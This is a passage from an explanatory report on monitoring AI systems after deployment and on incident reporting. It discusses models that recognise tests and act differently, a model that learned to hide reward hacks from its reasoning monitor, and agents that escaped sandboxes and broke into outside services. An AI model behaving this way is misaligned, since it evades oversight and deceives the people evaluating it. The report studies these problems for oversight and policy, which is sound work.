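One remedy is to run a second check on everything the first one flags. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it flags about 98 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones. About half the alarms are then correct, and staff can read them all in two or three days. The table shows what happens if the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

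| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | Harmful conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| 10% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

Two language models reading the same text are unlikely to make fully independent judgments. For example, a pharmacist who asks about lethal doses will look suspicious to both for the same reason. A second check is more useful if it draws on different evidence, such as which files the assistant opened.

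Looking at accounts instead of single conversations also helps. With a 1 per cent false alarm rate, an ordinary user who has 20 conversations has about a one in a thousand chance of setting off three or more alarms, while somebody who makes 20 harmful requests will almost certainly set off that many. The pharmacist is again the exception, because asking about lethal doses every day will set off alarms every day.

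All of this assumes the operator knows the monitor's error rates. The false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because nearly all conversations are harmless. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one harmful case. Operators therefore have to test their monitors on past abuse or on examples they have written themselves. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of those may catch a much smaller share of real attempts, because attackers invent new methods.

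### What a misuse report can't reveal

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it, banning accounts as it found them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

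The case is good evidence that monitoring can find a capable attacker, though it did so only after some of the break-ins. It doesn't show how many other campaigns Anthropic missed. If the company reports twice as many cases next year, the increase may come from more misuse or from better monitoring.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution is to count twice. If two separate methods find n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases turn up in both, the estimated total is:

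N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose the benefits office's monitor finds 60 attempts to open other people's files, a separate audit of the database records finds 20, and 12 attempts appear in both. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 attempts the audit found, or 60 per cent, so there were probably about 100 attempts in total, and both methods missed 32. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same clumsy attempts. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign doesn't include the figures needed for this calculation.

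A monitor also can't catch anything in conversations it never checks. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers didn't run on contractors' chats for the next eleven months. Whether or not any contractor misused the models, a detection rate means little unless we also know what share of conversations the monitor checks. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of the harmful conversations it checks, but checks only 90 per cent of the traffic, will catch about 89 per cent of all harmful conversations.

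### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human judges. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

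A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that some models do in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested than when they weren't, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

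Test results can be badly wrong if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. A thousand tests would find about two cases of misbehaviour instead of ten, and the developer would underestimate the model's rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five.

The problem was still unsolved in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. After incidents involving its models in cybersecurity work, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not alerted it to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) this severe. The company has added tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, but it says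 the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release.

Real use therefore provides evidence that tests can't. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluators said that weeks of public use without major incidents had made them more confident in the model. How much confidence this justifies depends on whether anyone would have noticed an incident. If a model completes n separate tasks and nobody observes an incident, then with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is below about:

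3 / (n × d)

where d is the chance of noticing an incident that does happen. After 100,000 tasks with d = 1, the limit is 3 in 100,000. If people notice only one incident in ten, the limit is 3 in 10,000. For a model that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught, d could be very small, and a clean record would then prove little.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can check this text for signs of trouble. Suppose the benefits office asks an AI agent to clear a backlog of applications, and the agent writes that marking them all as reviewed would be quicker than reading them. Someone checking only the office's records would see an empty queue, but the reasoning would show how the agent emptied it.

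Rao and colleagues quote Baker and colleagues, who see promising early signs in this method but want more research on how to build the monitors. Baker and colleagues also expect developers to pay a "monitorability tax", meaning that they may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs to keep the reasoning readable.

The method depends on the model writing down what actually drives its behaviour, and training can weaken that link. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less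 frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

These percentages measure different things, so they are easier to compare as counts. Suppose the model used 100 hacks in a given period at the start, and that hacks rose in proportion to the signs of them, to 126. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would have caught 89 at the start and 80 at the end, while its misses rose from 11 to 46. Staff who watched only the alarms would have thought that cheating had fallen by a tenth, although it had risen by a quarter.

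This is probably because training strengthens whatever raises the score. A model that loses points for hacks it discusses can avoid the penalty by dropping either the hack or the discussion, but if it drops only the discussion, it still earns points for the hack. This doesn't require a plan to deceive. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

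Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures can't show how common silent hacking is in its products. They are consistent with Baker and colleagues' 2025 finding that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" taught it to hide its intentions while it went on cheating. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

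Other companies have had similar trouble. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August document, the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors training, which the company modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

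Models may also differ in how much control they have over what they write in their chain of thought. Cheng points to CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this control, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A high score makes a chain of thought with no signs of misbehaviour less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything.

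### Does Anthropic's monitoring support its claim of low risk?

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Anthropic had rated the same risk as very low in February.

Monitoring is only one part of Anthropic's argument. The company first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to the company. After that it turns to safeguards, which include measures that block some actions in advance and software that reviews records of what agents have done inside the company. This review can reveal a pattern of sabotage in time to repair the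 damage, but it can't undo an irreversible act. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

The company considers these safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on this last kind of misalignment being absent and on the models being unable to hide much.

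Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar view for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the examples.

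Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That study was about AI systems that speed up AI research, so it doesn't settle how good the monitoring of misalignment is.

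Anthropic stands by its rating. It says it paused riskier training environments for several weeks and extended its review of records to most other internal uses of advanced agents. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These changes increase the share of activity that the monitors cover. To show that the monitors also detect misbehaviour in that activity, Anthropic would have to plant realistic examples and publish how many the monitors caught.

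If METR is right that the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, the low rating will be harder to defend as models become more capable, unless monitoring or alignment training also improves.

### Does NIST's theorem support continuous monitoring?

NIST (2026) announced on 9 June that a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, "supports transition to a continuous-monitor-and-update security model" for AI. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that no finite set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt. The proof adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

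The proof concerns a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. Take a forbidden prompt x and a number n, and consider this statement:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n

Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so if there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, T must be true of some of them. If the checker could confirm T for one of these prompts, someone could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T, and then outputs the prompt in question. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store (20 bits for a million), so for a large enough n, the program is shorter than n. It would then output a prompt that, according to the checker,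 no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm T for any forbidden prompt when n is that large.

Vassilev assumes that an AI system's decisions are all computations, and at first that prompts can be any length. He then gives a version of his argument for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large for anyone to test them all.

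The argument works for statements like T, but T is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem would apply even to a filter that rejected every message, yet that filter would let nothing harmful through. A useful filter has to let ordinary questions pass, and people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways. That is a good reason to expect some harmful prompts to get through, but it comes from experience with language and attackers, not from the proof. Vassilev also cites more direct evidence from a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

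Even on Vassilev's own reading, the theorem shows only that every filter has some prompt that gets past it. It doesn't show how rare such prompts are or how hard they are to find, and Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding them. *NIST acaba de demostrar matemáticamente que tus guardrails de IA siempre fallarán* (2026), a Spanish blog post from TIC's en la Web, exaggerates the result in its headline, which claims that guardrails "will always fail".

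The theorem also doesn't favour monitoring over other defences. Vassilev counts monitoring, drift detection and audit records among the checkers, so whatever the theorem implies about filters also applies to monitors, and to every updated version of either. He advises continually searching for new harmful prompts and updating the rules, which he says "may be effective" because prompts that beat the old rules may not beat the new ones. This is sensible, but how much it reduces harm has to be measured.

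The benefits office can protect its files without recognising every harmful prompt. If the database returns only the records of the claimant who has signed in, the assistant can't pass on anyone else's file, however cleverly someone words the request. The office would still want to count attempts to get other people's files and check now and then that the restriction works.

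## Who can see what goes wrong, and who is told?

The benefits office can restrict access to its files because it owns the database. But it only rents the model, so it can't inspect how the developer trained it and may not find out what changed in a new version. The developer may know little about how the office uses the model. Rao and colleagues list both problems as gaps, which they classify under poor visibility into models and an "immature information sharing ecosystem".

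### One failure, four parties

Suppose the developer updates its model in June. The old version read "07/08/2026" as 8 July, as Americans do, but the new one sometimes reads it as 7 August. When claimants ask the assistant for their appeal deadline, some get a date that is a month too late. They appeal at the end of July, and the office rejects their appeals.

| Party | What it sees | What it lacks | What limits sharing |
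|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant (user) | One confident answer, then a rejection letter | Other claimants' answers; any sign that the model changed | Little, but few people know whom to tell |
| Benefits office (deployer) | Conversations, traces, a few more late appeals | What the update changed; other customers' complaints | Privacy law and its contracts |
| Cloud company (host) | Normal traffic, response times and error rates | Whether the answers are right | Contracts that usually bar it from reading customers' data |
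| Developer | The update; complaints from several customers | Most business customers' conversations; the outcome of appeals | Trade secrets, promises of confidentiality, fear of lawsuits |

A caseworker who receives a late appeal will probably assume that the claimant was careless. The office's complaint count won't help much either. If the office normally gets two complaints a month about deadlines and the fault doubles that to four, the increase could easily be chance, which alone would produce four or more in about one month in seven. But if 30 counties use the same model and see the same increase, together they get 120 complaints instead of 60, which chance would practically never produce. The counties could find the fault without showing anyone a conversation, but they would need somebody to collect their 30 counts and add them up.

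The law limits what companies can share. Rao and colleagues quote Pratt and Tanjaya, who point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully share without consent, and that a developer's privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. Bommasani and colleagues add "legal exposure" and trade secrets as barriers to sharing.

These limits matter less for a fault that someone can reproduce. Once the office suspects that dates are the problem, a caseworker can invent a letter with the deadline 07/08/2026, ask the assistant about it 50 times, and send the developer the question, the model version and the number of wrong answers. None of this is personal data. Privacy law is a bigger obstacle earlier, when the office has only a vague suspicion and wants the developer to search real conversations for a pattern.

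### Personal accounts and unidentified agents

Some use of AI doesn't appear in the office's records. A caseworker might paste a claimant's long letter into a chatbot on her own phone. The office has no log of this, the company that runs the chatbot has a log that looks like any other private customer's, and the claimant doesn't know a chatbot was used. If the chatbot's summary leaves out a medical condition and the caseworker refuses the claim, anyone who reviews the case later will see only a human mistake.

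Blocking chatbots on the office network doesn't stop staff from using them on their phones. An approved tool that works well is more likely to reduce the problem, but the office would still want to know how common the practice is, and staff may not admit to breaking a rule. A survey method called randomised response can help. Each of 300 employees secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 62 per cent answer "yes", the estimated share who use personal accounts is 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 24 per cent. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

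AI agents cause a similar problem for the people who receive their work. Suppose 500 claimants have agents fill in the office's online form, and every agent enters yearly income in the box for monthly income. The office sees 500 ordinary browser sessions and can't tell which product made the mistake, or whether a product was involved. If each agent carried an identifier showing its maker and version, the office could group the bad forms within minutes and contact the maker.

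Rao and colleagues describe such identifiers as neither standard nor mature. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0, the common system that lets one website act for a user on another, to give agents their own credentials. But Chan and colleagues warn that even an anonymous identifier can expose a user if someone combines it with times and details of what the agent did. A hostile user can also easily remove hidden marks from AI-written text. Identifiers would therefore help most with honest mistakes, such as the one about income, and least with agents whose operators don't want anyone to find them.

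They may not help much with agents that escape their operators' control either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a testing sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents*. OpenAI later disclosed that the same incident had reached four more public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held the records that explained who and why. A service that hadn't noticed the agents would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell it.

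### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators could see more than any one customer and have less reason than the developer to play down a fault. But one workshop attendee complained that their evaluations "are often one-off events". An evaluator who tested the benefits office's model in May would have found that it read dates correctly, but that finding would have been out of date in June. To catch the fault, the evaluator would need an account that stays open and permission to rerun the same tests after each update. This is a modest request, because the tests use the evaluator's own questions and expose no customer's data.

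Finding other faults requires deeper access. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. For commercial and legal reasons, developers are most reluctant to share their training data, even when evaluators need it more than anything else.

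Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, for evaluations, and asks why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. A firm that investigates break-ins knows how to preserve evidence and reconstruct what an intruder did, while METR specialises in measuring what AI agents can do on their own and what risks follow from that. A company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers needs both kinds of expertise. Using more evaluators would also make each one less dependent on a single developer's goodwill, which matters when the developer can veto a report, as Anthropic could with METR's review.

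### Open-weight models

The county could avoid depending on the supplier by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers. It would then control when the model changes, so the June update would have reached claimants only after the office chose to install it. The county could also keep every conversation on site and let an evaluator examine the model's internals.

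But the developer would not see how the county, or anyone else who downloaded the model, used it. One attendee called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". When OpenAI found that its GPT-4o update flattered users, it could restore the old version for everyone in about a day. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people hear of it. Those who have adapted the old version must repeat that work on the new one. Some won't bother, and anyone using the model to produce illegal images will keep the old copy.

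Developers can still learn something from the number of downloads and from the adapted versions that people publish. But a download count is a poor measure of use, because a single download may serve a million people or never be run. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers and organisations that deploy them know more, but no one has to combine what they know. Srikumar and colleagues, also cited in NIST AI 800-4, note that reviewing how people use a model after release takes continuing resources. A university or small company that gives its model away may have no income to pay for this work.

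### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators that its public disclosures meet, such as whether it reports how people use its model. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues found that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The subjects companies disclosed least about included the use and impact of their models after release, training data, and computing power.

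The fall probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition added indicators on usage data and monitoring, where disclosure is weak, and scored some companies for the first time. Companies also earn points for openness, not safety, so one that publishes alarming figures about its users can score as well as one that publishes reassuring figures. The low marks on use after release are more informative than the average. They agree with what Bommasani and colleagues wrote about the 2024 edition, that many developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors this or passes on what its customers report. Some developers therefore don't disclose this information because they don't have it, and demanding disclosure wouldn't by itself give it to them.

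### Incidents, flaws and vulnerabilities

One attendee asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" and added, "Unclear still." The answer depends partly on whether the person has found a flaw, an incident or a security vulnerability. A flaw is a condition in a system that leads to undesirable effects or breaks a policy. The misreading of dates is a flaw from the day of the update, even if nobody has yet asked about a deadline. An incident is an event, such as a family losing its appeal because of the wrong date. A security vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, for example by wording a request so that the assistant reveals someone else's file.

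Software companies have long handled vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure. A researcher tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix (often 90 days), and then publishes the details. Two proposals that Rao and colleagues cite would extend this practice to AI flaws unrelated to hacking.

Cattell and colleagues argue that nobody can call an answer a flaw without some account of what the system should do. They want developers to explain what a system should do more fully in model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, and they propose an independent panel to settle disputes. The wrong date is easy to classify as a flaw, but a model that gives blunter medical advice than a rival might be flawed or merely different, and the developer shouldn't be the only judge of that.

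AI models also differ from ordinary software in that the same trick often works on models from several companies, so a researcher who warns only one company leaves the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a central body that passes each report to every company it concerns. The form would have to record how often the flaw appears, because a developer who can't reproduce a rare flaw may dismiss the report. If a model misreads a date once in 50 tries, for example, a developer who repeats the question 20 times has a two in three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

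Neither proposal addresses the lack of a quick repair. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code within 90 days, but an AI developer may need to retrain the model, which may introduce new faults. Publishing a harmful flaw on schedule could then help people misuse it, but waiting for a perfect repair could keep it secret forever. A sensible compromise would be to tell deployers early so they can add their own checks, and withhold from the public the exact wording that triggers the flaw.

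### Why incident databases disagree

Three public collections record what has gone wrong. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions about alleged harms and near misses, mostly links to news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan the world's news and classify incidents, as well as hazards that could have led to harm but didn't. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of risk and severity.

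Their totals differ because they count different things. Agarwal and Nene, quoted by Rao and colleagues, write that "each database uses its own criteria". Software that scans news in many languages will find events that no volunteer submits, but it will sometimes split one event into two or include an article that an editor would reject. A warning that a chatbot might help criminals could count as a hazard in the OECD's monitor but not appear in the AI Incident Database. MIT's tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, so it can't be used to confirm that database's count.

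All three depend on the press, which attendees at NIST's workshops saw as a weakness. Suppose that in one year AI systems give 10,000 families wrong advice about benefits, and journalists report one case in 5,000. Ten chatbots also insult customers in an amusing way, and journalists report half of them. A database built from the news would hold two cases of wrong advice and five insults. A yearly rise in the total may also mean only that editors have become more interested in AI.

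Estimating the number of missing cases from the overlap between two databases, as ecologists do with fish, doesn't work well here. Both databases include the famous cases and miss the obscure ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. The undercount could be large. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had escaped from testing environments and broken into real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Their figure is a guess, but a news-based database could include only the disclosed escapes.

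The databases still help people learn what kinds of failure are possible. A hospital planning a chatbot can look up how other chatbots went wrong and test for the same faults. But the entries, like other news of AI failures, don't show how likely each fault is.

### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to share

Attendees spoke of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", which may keep even well-meaning companies from reporting. Suppose ten companies make similar models, and each has an incident it could report. Reporting costs a company $1 million in lost sales and legal fees, but saves each of the other nine $200,000 because they can check for the same fault. If all ten reported, each would gain $800,000 overall. But a company that kept quiet while the other nine reported would gain $1.8 million.

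Companies sometimes publish their failures in detail. But Anthropic's accounts of its bugs and OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o came after users had complained, when staying silent would have done them more harm than being open. Anthropic did report the 2025 espionage campaign before the public knew about it, but that report described an attack by outsiders and showed the company catching them, which is easier to publish than a mistake of one's own. These examples don't suggest that companies would volunteer an embarrassing failure that nobody else had seen.

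One way to encourage companies to share information is to reduce the legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some lawsuits when they exchange technical details of cyberattacks. Companies seem to value this protection. In November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators, citing threats from AI, asked Congress to renew the law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). But the law deals with threats to computer security, so it would be little use to a developer that wanted to warn its rivals about misread dates.

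Another way is to share reports only among companies that contribute their own. In the example, a company would then gain $800,000 by joining and nothing by staying out. But a member can report its trivial incidents and hide the serious ones, and the others may never know. An outside body with some power to inspect records could check for this, which is one argument for a legal duty to report. Confidential sharing also leaves out claimants, who might want to know why they lost their appeals.

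### What the government did after March

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, two months after it published NIST AI 800-4. Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave the keynote on how organisations identify, prioritise and respond to AI incidents, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). NIST's opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe two lines of work. One would update existing advice on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI systems. The other would recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". A chatbot that gives wrong appeal dates is malfunctioning, but it would not be a high priority under that focus.

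The workshop drew more than 400 people, and NIST reported their views in November in Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the report, lists the remaining work. NIST wants to revise its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources to help model developers prepare. The list also includes monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. Attendees had raised most of these subjects in the spring of 2025. "Who's responsible for remediating incidents?" was an open question then, and NIST still listed it as future work eighteen months later.

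Practical advice came sooner on the narrower subject of incident response. On 16 October, after the summer's escapes, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The three practices on reporting ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

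The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An event can be both a control incident, because the AI system is its source, and a cybersecurity incident, because its target is a computer system or its data.

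The table applies these definitions to the benefits office. The last two rows assume the office also uses an agent to clear a backlog of cases.

| Event | AI incident? | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a wrong date and a family loses its appeal | Yes | No | No |
| Someone tricks the assistant into showing another person's file | Yes | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
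| The agent uses a caseworker's password to close cases it had no authority to close | Yes, if anyone suffers harm | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries the same thing and the database refuses | Perhaps, as a near miss | Perhaps | Near miss |

The practices address several complaints in the March report. One attendee had said it was unclear what the plan was "when an anomaly is detected". Under the practices, organisations should have a written policy for responding to particular events, have ways to stop an agent quickly, and run drills. They should also open a channel for outsiders to report problems, so an organisation in Hugging Face's position would know whom to contact. They should work with independent auditors too, although the practices are voluntary and don't give auditors a right of access.

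Johnson notes that the guidance cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in test environments, because there was too much data for people to read.

The document is less help with comparing incidents, because it has each organisation set its own criteria and severity scores and leaves a common score to future work. If one company calls an escape minor and another calls the same kind of escape serious, nobody can add up their reports. The incident databases already have this problem. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance also includes incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. A company that followed the press release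 would leave out the harmless escapes, which are the least damaging ones to learn from.

### What this leaves open for systems in use

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. Hale's trade summary, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), specifically mentions unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The document says the practices "may also apply" to deployers of such agents. The NSA goes further and urges all organisations that use these systems to adopt the practices, because control incidents can also happen after release.

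Some of the advice carries over easily to the benefits office. The office should give its agent access only to the files it needs, practise what to do when something goes wrong, and decide in advance who can switch the agent off. Switching it off is a harder decision than stopping a laboratory test, which only leaves an experiment unfinished, because thousands of people would lose a service, including the many who would have got a correct answer. The office needs to know how bad a fault must be to justify that, and whether it can switch off only the answers about deadlines.

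The wrong appeal dates show a larger omission. They were not a control incident, because the assistant made a mistake while staying within its limits. Most failures that deployers meet are probably of this kind. For these failures, the incident guidance that the March report described as missing is still missing, and it is still unclear whether the developer, the host or the office should tell the families.

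The sharpest public criticism so far also concerns victims. Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves them "dangerously exposed" in an opinion article of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which helps businesses detect and respond to attacks on their cloud systems, so he has a commercial interest in the victims' side of the problem. The criticism is partly unfair, since the guidance tells operators to coordinate with affected parties and to accept reports from them. But the guidance is written mainly for the organisations that run the agents. A company that finds an intruder in its network needs to know other things, such as how to tell whether the intruder is an agent, what evidence to keep, and how to make a developer answer.

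Claimants who lost their appeals are worse off than a company like that, because they may never suspect an intruder or a fault. The office can notify them only if it knows who they are. If it deletes transcripts after ninety days, as its privacy rules require, and discovers the misread dates in November, the conversations from June and July are gone. It could still write to everyone who filed a late appeal that summer, or reopen those cases without asking for proof of what the assistant told them. Either step would miss people who saw that the real deadline had passed and never appealed.

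## Who is required to monitor, and by what standard?

No one could tell the families about the wrong appeal dates unless someone was looking for such mistakes. People at NIST's workshops couldn't agree on whose job that is. One asked, "Who should do monitoring?" and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. Lawmakers have since answered them in different ways for some systems, but they have mostly not specified how well a system must perform.

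### Risk, use and audits

It isn't obvious whether the law should make the benefits office or the developer responsible for monitoring. The office would find faults that only the developer can fix, and the developer would have to wait for customers to pass on what they know.

Attendees also asked whether monitoring should be "risk-based, or tailored to the use case". An office might use the same model to draft its newsletter and to advise people on appeals. A rule based on the model's capabilities would treat both uses alike, while a rule based on use would require more monitoring for the appeals. Ordinary software with AI features is harder to classify. A word processor that suggests sentences doesn't normally need a monitoring plan, but it does if a caseworker uses the suggestions in refusal letters.

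Another open question is how monitoring differs from an audit. In ordinary usage, an audit is a check at a set time, against criteria written beforehand, by someone who doesn't run the system. The office is monitoring when it counts correct answers each week. An outside reviewer who re-marks 100 of those answers and reports whether the office followed its own rules is doing an audit. The reviewer needs the office's records, but the office shouldn't be the only one checking them because it has a reason to mark its own answers generously. One attendee asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

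### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set monitoring duties for them in its 2025 memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21. The main duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions in diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects or handling applications for federal benefits. An agency may decide that a particular use in these categories is not high-impact, but it has to document its reasons and publish a summary. Having a person approve each decision doesn't automatically exempt the system.

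For high-impact uses, agencies must carry out testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Their monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or setting. NIST later gave similar purposes for monitoring. OMB sets no frequency, sample size or minimum accuracy. An agency must have a plan to stop using a system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and the agency decides what that level is.

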